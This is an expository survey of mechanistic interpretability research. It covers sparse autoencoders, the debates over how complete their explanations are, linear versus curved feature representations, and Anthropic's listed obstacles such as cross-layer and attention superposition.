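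To find out how much of the layer the features captured, Bricken and colleagues replaced its activations with the SAE's reconstruction. This increased the loss by 21% as much as switching the layer off did, so they said that the features recovered 79% of the loss. A dictionary of 131,072 features recovered 94.5%. These figures measure how well the SAE reconstructs the layer, and they would be the same even if nobody understood any of the features. A stricter test would replace each feature's activation with the value predicted from its written description, but they estimated that this would cost at least $12,500 for 100,000 features on a single passage of 4,096 tokens.

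The number of features turned out to be a more fundamental problem than the computation needed to learn them. The smallest dictionary had one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. A dictionary with 4,096 features had three. One responded mostly to letters and another to digits. The third looked arbitrary until the researchers noticed that it responded to base64 that encodes ordinary text. Larger dictionaries had even more base64 features, and one had over a hundred features for the word "the" in different contexts. The researchers called this feature splitting.

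Bricken and colleagues suggested that smaller dictionaries summarise a finer set of true features, in which case choosing the exact number of features matters less. They also acknowledged that the question of the correct number might have no answer. That would be fine for someone studying base64, but it would be a problem for the 2022 plan, which called for a complete list of features.

### Was it an engineering problem?

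Olah made his statement the day after this paper was published. The paper's claim was slightly more guarded: a large part of the agenda would now depend on "a difficult engineering and scaling problem".

There were good reasons for the change of mind. In May, the team had been unsure whether anyone could extract convincing features from a real model. By October, two groups working in parallel had done it, and Neel Nanda, who was not on Anthropic's team, had replicated the main result on another one-layer model. Olah's greatest worry had been that the features existed but nobody could extract them, and these results made that much less likely.

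But engineers need to know when they have succeeded, and Bricken and colleagues wrote that they were still "wandering in the dark" about how to recognise good features. They had no agreed definition of a feature and no measure they trusted more than human judgement. More computing power would not settle either issue. Scale alone might also not fix a problem found in Nanda's replication, where more than half of the features were very rarely active. Nearly all of these had almost the same encoder direction, which Nanda could not interpret.

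### The 99% argument

Eight weeks later, Nanda debated the field's prospects with Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris, two sceptics from the safety organisation Redwood Research. Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues published the exchange as *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (2023).

Greenblatt argued that figures such as 79% are much less impressive than they look. Most of a language model's advantage over a crude baseline comes from simple things like grammar and common phrases. By this measure, GPT-2 small, a weak model from 2019, already has most of GPT-4's advantage. Suppose a baseline has a loss of 7 and a strong model has a loss of 2. An explanation that recovers 95% of the difference has a loss of 2.25, which a much weaker model might reach on its own. The explanation could then cover only what the weaker model does and miss whatever makes the strong one dangerous. Greenblatt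 estimated that an explanation recovering less than 98% would reduce GPT-4 to the level of GPT-3.5, and put the necessary standard at about 99%.

Nanda found this compelling but didn't accept the threshold. The difference between two models may be concentrated in a few places where only the stronger one gets the answer right, and researchers could study those. Some of the lost performance may also come from the test, since replacing activations puts a model in a state that never occurred in training. But Nanda, too, was fairly pessimistic about listing every feature to prove a model safe, which might require 99.9%. By July 2025, Nanda had given up hope of fully reverse-engineering models and told the interviewer Rob Wiblin that interpretability was one useful tool among many.

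The 99% figure was a rough calculation that Greenblatt meant to double-check, and it applies to explaining a whole model. The sceptics had a different objection to using a dictionary as an alarm. They argued that researchers who want to know when a model is thinking about deception can train a probe on examples instead. Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, replied in the comments that labelled examples are sometimes not good enough. In any set of statements that people can label, "this is true" and "people believe this" will nearly always coincide, so nobody can tell which one a probe has learned. A dictionary might contain a separate feature for each. Greenblatt answered that, because of feature splitting, researchers might instead find 30,000 features that all look somewhat like truth, with no way to tell which one matters.

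### The giraffe objection

In the comments, Lucius Bushnaq questioned whether SAE features are the model's own units. Bushnaq imagined a network that draws animals on request. Its first half reads the request and sets fifty variables, such as furriness, size and tail length, and its second half draws whatever they describe. An SAE trained on the second half, using requests for many different animals, will probably find a "giraffe" feature and an "elephant" feature, because each animal is rare and has its own combination of settings. But the second half has no concept of a giraffe, so an explanation in terms of giraffes would miss how the network works. If someone sets the variables by hand to describe a unicorn, the second half will draw one, even if it has never drawn one before.

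In Olah's distinction between composition and superposition, the fifty variables are a compositional code. The sparsity penalty can turn it into a local one, because one active "giraffe" feature incurs a smaller penalty than fifty active property features. Bricken and colleagues had raised the same possibility about their many features for "the", although they suspected that the model did treat some of these combinations as units.

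A commenter called nostalgebraist thought the objection was weaker for language models, which do thousands of different things but only a few at a time. Giving each task its own fifty variables would take more dimensions than the model has, so the tasks have to share space, and sparsity is the right tool for separating them. The limited size of a dictionary would also favor efficient use of its entries, and fifty properties need fewer entries than a thousand kinds of animal.

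This reply makes it plausible that SAEs find the right units in some cases, but it doesn't show that they do. The penalty and the dictionary size have opposing effects, and the researchers set both.

Marks raised a related concern, that an SAE might pick up patterns in the text that the model never learned. To test this, Marks and colleagues randomised the weights of Pythia-70M and trained SAEs on the result. Most of the features had no discernible pattern, and the best ones responded to single tokens. Bricken and colleagues had found something similar after shuffling their model's weights. But both groups relied mainly on looking at the features. Greenblatt noted that Anthropic's automated scores had been similar for the real and shuffled models, possibly because single-token features are easy to describe. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) later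 put much more emphasis on that similarity.

### 2024: SAEs on commercial models

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) tested the scaling part of Olah's forecast within eight months. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, they applied SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic was selling at the time, by training three dictionaries on the residual stream halfway through the model.

| Features in the dictionary | Dead at the end of training | Live features, approximately |
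|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million |

The method worked on a much larger model than the one from October. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and photographs, although the SAE had trained only on text. Others responded to security flaws in code or to lying and deception. Templeton and colleagues warned against reading much into the lying and deception features, since a model can represent lying without doing it.

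They also found that the SAE's loss fell predictably as they used more computing power, and relied on this to decide how large a dictionary to train and for how long. Sharkey's fear that real models would be out of reach had not come true. In that respect, superposition had become a problem that a well-funded laboratory could plan for.

About two weeks later, OpenAI showed that dead features were also partly an engineering problem. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Leo Gao and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4, and only 7% of them were dead. They dropped the sparsity penalty and kept only the k largest activations for each input. This also fixed a known problem with the penalty, that it makes activations too small. If one feature has to reproduce the number 2 and λ is 1, the total (2 − f)² + f is lowest at f = 1.5 instead of 2.

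Neither dictionary came close to the complete list of features that Elhage and colleagues had wanted. Templeton and colleagues counted a feature as dead if it never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens. A genuine feature that activates once in 10 million tokens has about a 37% chance of being counted as dead by this test, and Elhage and colleagues had worried in 2022 about missing features of this kind. The residual stream was also an easier target than the MLP layers because it was smaller and required less compute. A dictionary for one point in the stream describes what the model represents there, but not how the next MLP layer computes with it.

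Both SAEs also left a substantial part of the activations unexplained. Templeton and colleagues reported that their reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance. Gao and colleagues measured the loss in performance as Greenblatt had recommended, by estimating how much computing power it would take to train a model with the same loss. When they replaced GPT-4's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, it performed about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

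This is a large loss by Greenblatt's standard, and the figure is optimistic because it assumes people understand all 16 million features perfectly. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, had predicted in the debate's comments that better methods would not reach 99% while keeping explanations sparse, because models really are that messy. John Wentworth, another commenter, thought the methods were just primitive. The 2024 results could not settle which of them was right. Some of GPT-4's lost performance may come from the disturbance that any replacement causes, as Nanda had argued, but the rest would be information that GPT-4 uses and the dictionary does not contain.

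## 2022 to 2026: Features that are not single straight directions

Sparse autoencoders rebuild activation vectors by adding up directions, which makes sense only if models build them that way too. This assumption, called the linear representation hypothesis, is that features correspond to directions in activation space and combine by addition. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) credits the idea to 2013 work on word embeddings. In such embeddings, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is roughly the vector for "queen".

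If models stored features in some other way, most of the field's tools would fail together. Suppose an activation vector is x = a·u + b·v, where u and v are the directions of two features and a and b are their strengths. A neuron with incoming weights w receives

w · x = a (w · u) + b (w · v).

The number w · u acts as the weight from the first feature to the neuron. It stays the same whatever the second feature does, so researchers can read weights feature by feature. A linear probe can recover a with one dot product, and researchers can steer the model (change its behaviour) by adding more of u. Nanda and colleagues also point out that, because the residual stream is a running sum, any linear function of it splits into one contribution per component, so researchers can see where a feature came from.

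If a feature had no fixed direction u, probes would miss it, adding a vector would have unpredictable effects, a dictionary would contain fragments of it, and the weights would have no constant meaning.

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that even in a linear code, the direction that represents a feature and the direction that reads it can be almost at right angles. For example, suppose the activation is au + bv, where u = (0.1, 1), v = (0, 1), and a and b are the feature values. The probe (10, 0) recovers a exactly, because it ignores the coordinate that v uses, yet it points 84 degrees away from u. The probe has to be long for this to happen, because if it and the feature's vector both have lengths close to 1, they must be closely aligned.

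### Reading an Othello board

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move flips any line of the opponent's discs trapped between the new disc and another of the player's own. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model received only lists of squares and had to predict a legal next move. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time. The researchers then removed one of the four possible opening moves from the training data, which excluded a quarter of all possible games. The error rate was still only 0.02%, so the model had not simply memorised games.

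They then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. The error rate of linear probes never fell below 20.4%, not much better than the 26.7% on an untrained model. A non-linear probe with one hidden layer got the error rate down to 1.7%, compared with 25.4% on an untrained model.

To test whether the model used this information, Li and colleagues adjusted its activations step by step until the non-linear probe decoded a board with one square changed. The model then mostly predicted moves legal on the altered board, even when no legal game could have produced that board. The model therefore seemed to use a feature that was not a direction. In 2023, Nanda wrote in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* that a genuinely non-linear code would have been a reason to be "notably more pessimistic about mechanistic interpretability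 working".

Nanda found a neuron that responded to white on D1 and black on E2 on odd-numbered moves, and to the opposite colours on even-numbered moves. Because the model plays both sides, it represents whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, rather than whether the disc is black or white. Linear probes using the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty" outperformed the earlier non-linear probes that used colours.

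| Probe and labels | Lowest error, Li and colleagues | Lowest error, Nanda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Linear: black, white, empty | 20.4% | 25.0% |
| Non-linear: black, white, empty | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Linear: mine, yours, empty | not tested | 0.4% |

Labelling discs "black" or "white" rather than "mine" or "yours" is particularly bad for a linear probe. Let m be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. A disc is black when m × t = 1. The model stores m along a direction, so a black disc pushes the activations one way on black's turn and the opposite way on white's. A linear probe can't multiply m by t, for the same reason that no single threshold neuron could pick out black circles and red squares from the compositional code. A probe with one hidden layer can, and Nanda suspected that the non-linear probe had learned to compute the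 colours this way from two linear features.

Nanda and colleagues confirmed the new labels with simple steering. They changed the owner of a disc in the model's internal board state by adding a "mine" or "yours" vector to the residual stream at each layer. This left an average of 0.10 errors in the predicted set of legal moves, compared with 0.12 for the earlier step-by-step method and 2.72 with no intervention. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found the linear representation of the board even in a one-layer model. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) treated it as background knowledge.

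Olah had predicted this reinterpretation of the obstacle. According to Nanda, he had said on record that he expected the probe to be doing computation on top of a linear code, while Martin Wattenberg, one of Li's co-authors, had expected a truly non-linear code. Wattenberg later wrote the 2023 paper with Nanda. A successful prediction is better evidence for the hypothesis than an explanation found afterwards, but this one concerned a small model of a board game, and Nanda called the evidence moderate.

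Nanda and colleagues took the case as a warning against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model. They also gave an example of how relabelling can go too far. A model that computes gravity might have a neuron whose activation is the square of the distance between two objects. Researchers could call this a non-linear code for distance or a linear code for squared distance, which is the quantity in Newton's formula. If they may choose any label, they can describe almost any code as linear. The Othello labels are more than a convenient choice because other evidence supports them. Some attention heads, for instance, attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's.

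### Regions instead of directions

In November 2022, Black, Sharkey and colleagues at Conjecture published *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, which challenged the idea that features are directions on mathematical grounds. They started from the fact that a ReLU neuron is either on or off. As long as no neuron switches, the network is a single linear map plus a constant. The network therefore divides its input space into flat-sided regions, called polytopes, each with its own map. The six-neuron network that outputs absolute values has eight polytopes, one for each combination of input signs. Where the first two inputs are positive and the third is negative, it outputs (x₁, x₂, −x₃).

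Black and colleagues tested whether making an activation vector longer only strengthens the same features, as it should if directions carry meaning. They scaled up one layer's activations for a picture of a cougar, and the network changed its answer to "cheetah". A longer vector can turn on later neurons that their biases had kept off, which moves the network into another polytope. They proposed groups of neighbouring polytopes as the units of meaning, because neighbours differ only in whether one neuron is on and so usually apply similar maps.

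They derived three predictions. The first was that small regions of activation space would have a single meaning even where directions had several. Most of the clusters they found had one meaning, but so did most of the directions they found with a standard statistical method, which counts in favor of directions. The second was that more boundaries would separate pictures of different classes than pictures of the same class. This was true, and the difference grew in later layers, but it was small.

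The third was that dense boundaries would mark where a direction stops being valid. This was only partly right. Boundaries were densest about halfway between a normal activation and zero, even along random directions. When the researchers scaled activations up, the network often changed its answer where there were few boundaries.

The polytope description is exact for ReLU networks, but the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of neurons, and Black and colleagues had no way to split a region's meaning into parts that people could understand separately. They were not sure the benefits outweighed the drawbacks. The cougar experiment still matters for steering, because a vector that works at one strength may do something different at ten times that strength.

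### Two days after Saturday

Some features may be directions that can't be separated. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, asked when a two-dimensional feature is more than two one-dimensional ones. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into parts a and b that are statistically independent, so that

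p(a, b) = p(a) p(b),

or into parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude might be reducible in the first way and breeds of dog in the second. Real features rarely meet either condition exactly, so the researchers measured how close each one came.

"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" looked for irreducible features by grouping SAE dictionary entries that pointed in similar directions. It found circles in GPT-2 for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century. It also found circles for days and months in Mistral 7B, a larger open model.

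A circle is a natural way to do arithmetic that wraps around. Number the days from Monday = 0 to Sunday = 6, and place day k at

(cos(360° × k/7), sin(360° × k/7)).

With Monday as day 0, Saturday is day 5, at an angle of 257.1° and the point (−0.22, −0.97). Adding two days rotates it by 2 × 360°/7 = 102.9° to 360°, which is the same as 0°. That is the point (1, 0), or Monday. On a straight line, 5 + 2 = 7 would be past Sunday, day 6, and the model would need an extra step to subtract 7. The circle is also irreducible. Its two coordinates aren't independent, since a first coordinate of −0.22 narrows the day to Wednesday or Saturday.

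To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". They moved the activation for the starting day to another day's point on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the entire layer's activations with those from a prompt about the other day, so the circle carries information about which day the question concerns. This does not show that the models get the answer by rotating around the circle. GPT-2 also has the circles, but it solved only 8 of the 49 weekday problems, about as many as it would by guessing.

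The researchers found few other interpretable features of this kind. They did not know whether such features are rare or have more than two dimensions, or whether their method missed them.

### Dropping one dimension, keeping addition and scaling

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* of July 2024, Olah separated two claims that the definition in *Toy Models of Superposition* had mixed: that features are one-dimensional, and that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. He dropped the first and kept the second.

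"Composition as Addition" means that when several features are present, the activation vector is the sum of their separate vectors. "Intensity as Scaling" means that a stronger feature has a longer vector pointing the same way. A circle can satisfy both. For example, Saturday at half strength would be at (−0.11, −0.49), halfway along the line from the centre to Saturday's point. Because distance from the centre represents strength, only a change of angle can change the meaning.

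Olah thought that most interpretability work could adapt to such features with little change. Someone who wants to detect or strengthen "Saturday" still has a direction to work with. If addition and scaling failed, however, he thought it would be "back to the drawing board", and researchers would have to rethink how to understand weights.

There is a good case for calling this a clarification. The 2022 formula already included addition and scaling, which the tools depend on. The 2022 paper also promised an appendix on multidimensional features, but the team never published it. Engels and colleagues accepted the distinction and changed their original title, in which they had claimed that not all features are "linear". The revised hypothesis still rules out some possibilities, and Olah described what would follow if it were wrong.

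The original text stated that features correspond to directions, and the revision came after researchers had found features that apparently don't. The revision is a clarification for probing and steering, but a partial retreat from the 2022 safety plan, which called for a complete list of features. As Olah acknowledged, a continuous feature contains infinitely many directions, none of them privileged, so a list of directions would have no natural end and researchers would have to list curves and surfaces instead.

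*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the linear representation hypothesis has always been a family of hypotheses that differ in their criteria for treating two representations as the same.

### Storing position as size

A month after Olah's note, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, described networks that break the scaling rule. They trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), an older type of network that reads one token at a time and keeps a single running vector. The networks had to read up to nine random tokens, drawn from 30 symbols, and then repeat them in order. Networks of every size repeated at least 95% of sequences perfectly.

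Suppose a small network has read the tokens a, b and c. In simplified form, its vector is

h = E_a + 0.1 E_b + 0.01 E_c,

where E_a is the direction for token a. The largest part decides the first output, so the network produces a. It then receives a as its next input and removes E_a from the vector, which leaves b as the largest part. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network peels off one layer at a time.

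The vector is still the sum of its parts, but a part's length no longer indicates strength. Making the b part ten times longer changes the encoded position of b from second to first. The onion also has no separate direction for "b in second place", so it needs only 30 directions, while a linear code for this task would need 30 × 9 = 270. This helps a network with 64 dimensions.

As a causal test, the researchers tried to replace chosen tokens in the stored sequence, and counted an edit as successful if the network then repeated the altered sequence. A linear edit swapped the part of the vector that supposedly held a position, or a pair of neighbouring positions. The onion edit added the difference between the new and old token directions, scaled for the position.

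| Size of the network's vector | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear edit, single positions | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Linear edit, pairs of positions | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Onion edit | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

The two smallest networks evidently used only the onion code, which refutes the strong claim that networks learn nothing but linear codes. The onion code's relevance to large models is uncertain because it works only when a network reads its memory in a fixed order, and linear codes replaced it as the networks grew. Csordás and colleagues replied that language models also have to fit a very large number of features into a relatively small residual stream, so they may be under similar pressure. They did not test any transformers. Onion codes could still hinder the study of language models, but nobody has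 shown that they do.

In the largest networks (the last row of the table), linear edits worked perfectly, and the network seems to give each position its own set of dimensions. The onion edit still worked 94% of the time. The researchers think a flexible enough scaling rule can imitate separate dimensions. A successful edit therefore doesn't prove that the researcher has identified the network's code.

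### What happens if any code is allowed

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* why the natural response to onion codes, dropping the assumption of linearity and searching for codes of every kind, doesn't work. They studied causal abstraction, a formal way of testing whether a network carries out a given algorithm. The researcher chooses a map between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. The network passes the test if changing a variable through this map always changes the network's output in the same way as the algorithm's.

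Most researchers use linear maps, but the definition doesn't require them. Sutter and colleagues proved that, under reasonable assumptions, unrestricted maps can match any network to any algorithm. Intuitively, if the activations still identify the input, a powerful enough map can compute from them whatever the algorithm would have computed. Nanda had worried about an extreme version of this in Othello, a probe so powerful that it extracts the list of moves and reconstructs the board on its own.

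Linearity is therefore both a hypothesis about networks and a rule that stops researchers from hiding the computation in their own tools. Anyone who gives it up needs another rule, and Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy. Csordás and colleagues show that a non-linear code can be restricted enough to fail a test, which an unrestricted one cannot. Their onion edit had a fixed form, and when they removed its ability to scale with position, accuracy in the 64-dimensional networks fell from 87% to 21%.

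### Where the circles come from and what they do

By 2026, researchers had reported many curved arrangements of features, which they call manifolds. Gurnee et al. (2025) found curved representations in a model that had to track the length of a line of text. Curves can be useful even for a simple count because they can keep values further apart. If 100 values share a straight segment, neighbours are only about a hundredth of its length apart, but a curve that winds through several dimensions can separate them more within the same space. In 2024, Olah had suspected that models bend features for this kind of reason, and warned that dimensions that look like noise might be essential to the shape.

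A circle may also reflect the training text more than anything the model does with it. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026), Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues observed that how often two months appear together depends only on how many months apart they are. They proved that this symmetry produces the circle in word embeddings. A table of how often each pair of months appears together has sine and cosine waves as its basic components when it has this symmetry, and plotting the months by one such pair of waves puts them on a circle. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) showed that circles can also arise when a network compresses ordinary one-dimensional features, so a circle of months need not be a single two-dimensional feature.

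Olah had suggested that if a model placed "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, that would be some evidence of a continuous feature. Engels and colleagues had seen a similar effect, with "very early on Monday" moving Monday's activation towards Sunday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, repeated the test in Llama-3.1-8B with exact times. The activations shifted by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart, and irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" shifted them about as much.

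They also had the model complete sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Pushing the activation halfway to the next day changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally strong push along a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by more than an hour. When a prompt was ambiguous between two days, the activation usually stayed near one day's angle and moved towards the circle's centre, much as Olah's scaling rule would suggest.

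Gupta and colleagues concluded that the circle is better described as seven separate spokes, so it seems more like seven one-dimensional features than one continuous feature. But days are discrete, and a concept such as colour might behave differently. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) had found that a model's output changed smoothly when its activations were moved along a fitted curve, and proposed that steering should look for "the right geometry" instead of the right direction. Gupta and colleagues got smooth changes only when they intervened near the output. Interventions at earlier layers produced steps, with little change near each day and rapid change between days.

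Llama-3.1-8B also does not seem to calculate by rotating around these circles. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked it questions such as "what month is six months after August?" and found that it first adds 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. When they copied the relevant part of the activations into an unrelated addition problem, the model output the predicted sum, sometimes with an extra 100, in over 60% of cases, and it never output a month. The circle for the answer appeared only several layers after the addition.

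Much of the addition depends on 28 neurons in one layer. Switching them off cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%. These neurons also work with circles, but with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers rather than weeks or years. For example, a circle of period 10 keeps track of the last digit. These findings are compatible with the experiment by Engels and colleagues, because changing the starting day on the circle would also change the number the model adds. The weekday circle thus makes it possible to compute Monday from Saturday by rotation, but in this model at least, the circle seems mainly to identify the day.

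Dictionaries can still capture curved features, but they are harder to use. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) showed that an SAE can capture a curve with a small group of features that together span it, or with many features that each cover a short stretch. In the second case, someone reading the dictionary one entry at a time would see dozens of narrow features and could easily miss the curve.

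*How to track your tangent space* (2026) states an even weaker form of the hypothesis, the "weak linear representation hypothesis". It describes an activation as a sum of points from nearly orthogonal manifolds, only some of which are straight rays. Features still add in this version, but not every feature has to scale.

Describing activations as sums of features also has limits. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) studied how models represent the average and spread of a distribution of numbers. Combining a curve for the average with a curve for the spread did not reproduce the activations for both together, possibly because the two interact. Addition can still work if average and spread are treated as a single two-dimensional feature, but each fix of this kind makes the features larger. A layer that consisted of one huge curved feature would satisfy the weak hypothesis without being any easier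 to understand.

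## 2024 to 2026: Five further obstacles named in advance

*The Next Five Hurdles*, a note by Olah, listed obstacles that Anthropic's team expected to meet. It appeared in the July 2024 issue of *Circuits Updates*, where he also revised the definition of linearity. Olah wrote that a year earlier he would have named superposition as the most important open problem, followed by how to get from understandable parts to understanding the whole model. Work on SAEs had since made enough progress on superposition that it seemed a good time to ask what came next.

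His five hurdles were missing features, cross-layer superposition, attention superposition, interference weights and zooming out. He was fairly optimistic about them because they did not necessarily block one another, whereas superposition had made it hard even to investigate the problems behind it. Researchers could therefore work on the five in parallel, and they did, but the hurdles have turned out to be more interdependent than he hoped.

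### Missing features

Olah counted 13 million features found in Anthropic's work on Claude 3 Sonnet, including some for neighbourhoods of San Francisco. But Claude can also answer questions about small coffee shops there and which streets intersect. Olah estimated that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such businesses, streets and parks, which suggests at least a hundred times as many features, or more than a billion. Models may also have features that only recall memorised text, and these could be very numerous but very rarely active.

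Olah compared these features to dark matter, which astronomers know about only through its effects. An SAE can learn a feature only from inputs on which the feature is active. A feature active once in a billion tokens would have appeared about eight times in the 8 billion activation vectors that Bricken and colleagues used for their one-layer model. Olah thought that features rarer than some level might be impossible to find without a large breakthrough in efficiency.

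Rare features are also hard to check. In another note in the same issue, Anthropic researchers set out to test how reliably four known features respond to their topics. They had Claude search 160,000 snippets of text, about 20 million tokens, for passages on those topics, but it found too little about the Golden Gate Bridge to test that feature.

The San Francisco estimate is rough because it extrapolates from one city and assumes that each thing a model represents has its own feature. A model could instead represent a coffee shop by combining a feature for its street with one for its type of business, much like the compositional code for coloured shapes. The number of features would then grow far more slowly than the number of shops.

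Still, nobody has closed the gap, so missing features remain an obstacle for anyone who wants a complete list. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) mention that Anthropic was by then training dictionaries with tens of millions of features, and that they worried about ultimately needing billions. The conclusion that features are still missing is fairly firm, but the size of the gap is a guess.

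### Cross-layer superposition

The neurons that share a feature in superposition don't have to be in the same layer. Because the residual stream is a running sum, one layer might add a feature's direction with strength 0.4 and the next might add it with strength 0.6. All later layers then read a strength of 1, but a dictionary trained on the output of either layer alone will find only part of the feature. A feature also stays in the residual stream once a layer has written it, so separate dictionaries for twenty layers may find the same feature twenty times.

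Anthropic's first answer was the crosscoder, described in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* in October 2024. A crosscoder is an SAE that reads several layers and rebuilds all of them from a single list of features. Each feature has one activation but a separate direction for each layer.

A crosscoder shows what the layers represent, but not how an MLP layer computes its output. For that, researchers use a transcoder, which they train to predict an MLP layer's output from its input by way of sparse features. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, combined the two ideas in a cross-layer transcoder. Its features at layer ℓ read the residual stream x^ℓ, and they can contribute to the output of that MLP layer and of every later one:

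a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

ŷ^ℓ = W_dec^(1→ℓ) a^1 + W_dec^(2→ℓ) a^2 + … + W_dec^(ℓ→ℓ) a^ℓ.

JumpReLU is a ReLU that also sets small positive values to zero. The vector a^ℓ holds the activations of layer ℓ's features, and ŷ^ℓ is the predicted output of the MLP layer. In the example above, a single feature could supply both the 0.4 and the 0.6.

The researchers then replaced all the MLP layers of an 18-layer model with a cross-layer transcoder that had 10 million features. The top prediction stayed the same on 50% of test prompts. These prompts were harder than average because the test excluded tokens that the original model predicted with more than 80% confidence. Even so, a replacement whose top prediction differs from the model's half the time can't explain the model's output on an arbitrary prompt.

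So when Ameisen and colleagues study one prompt, they add a correction to each layer, equal to the difference between the MLP layer's real output and the transcoder's prediction. They also freeze the attention patterns, which are how strongly each head attends to each token. The result matches the original model's output exactly on that prompt, but only because the corrections supply everything the features don't explain.

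From this they draw an attribution graph. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the corrections (called error nodes) and the possible outputs. The edge from feature s to feature t has the strength

A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t),

where a_s is the activation of s and w(s→t) is the weight between the two features. A feature's incoming edges add up to its value before the JumpReLU, so a researcher can trace an answer back step by step.

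In the graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, for the sum 36 + 59, one set of paths estimates the size of the result and another works out its last digit. To test this, the researchers reversed the sign of the features for a final 6. The model answered 98 instead of 95, as though it had kept the tens digit and added 9 to 9. Reversing the features for a final 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The graph therefore showed the separate paths correctly but did not quite match what happens inside them.

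Anthropic's companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, reported that the graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts the team had tried. In some of the failures, error nodes hid the interesting part of the computation. When Claude refused a request for malware written with scrambled spelling, for example, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the source of the refusal. The largest transcoder for this model had 30 million features and still left a reconstruction error of about 22%. Missing features therefore limited what researchers could learn from the method, which had been designed to address a different obstacle.

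Cross-layer transcoders simplify the graphs. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders, one per layer, produced a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features. Cross-layer transcoders reduced the chain to features in the first layer. But the ordinary transcoders also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other across layers. If the real model does this too, the shorter graph is easier to read because it leaves out part of the mechanism.

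The researchers measured this risk by disturbing the corrected replacement and the original model in the same way. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical directions. The differences grew quickly over further layers. Cross-layer superposition in MLP layers is best classed as bypassed, but only with moderate confidence, because the superposition remains and the workaround can misrepresent how the model computes.

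### Attention superposition

An attention head determines which tokens to take information from and what information to move. Anthropic restated older work on heads in these terms in July 2025. A copying head, for example, turns a feature for X at one token into a "say X" feature at another. If attention superposition occurs, such behaviours would be spread over several heads, each also involved in other behaviours. Studying heads one at a time would then present the same problem as studying polysemantic neurons.

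The graphs of March 2025 didn't show why the model attends to one token rather than another, because they froze the attention patterns. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after another "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't explain why the model attended to that word. Ameisen and colleagues conceded that this could be seen as a regression, since the 2021 work on induction heads had explained the same behaviour in much smaller models.

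Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled much of this gap four months later. A head's score for a pair of tokens is qᵀWk, where q is the vector of the token that is looking, k is the vector of the token it might look at, and W comes from the head's weights. Suppose q is a sum of feature directions u_i with activations a_i, and k is a sum of directions v_j with activations b_j. The score is then

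Σ_i Σ_j a_i b_j (u_iᵀ W v_j),

plus terms for a bias and for whatever the features don't capture. Each term belongs to one pair of features, so researchers can rank the pairs and read the largest.

In the Aunt Sally case, the largest terms involved features for names in general and for names of aunts and uncles. The researchers removed the aunt-and-uncle features from the word "Sally", but only in the scores of the relevant heads. The model then stopped repeating the name and predicted generic aunt names instead.

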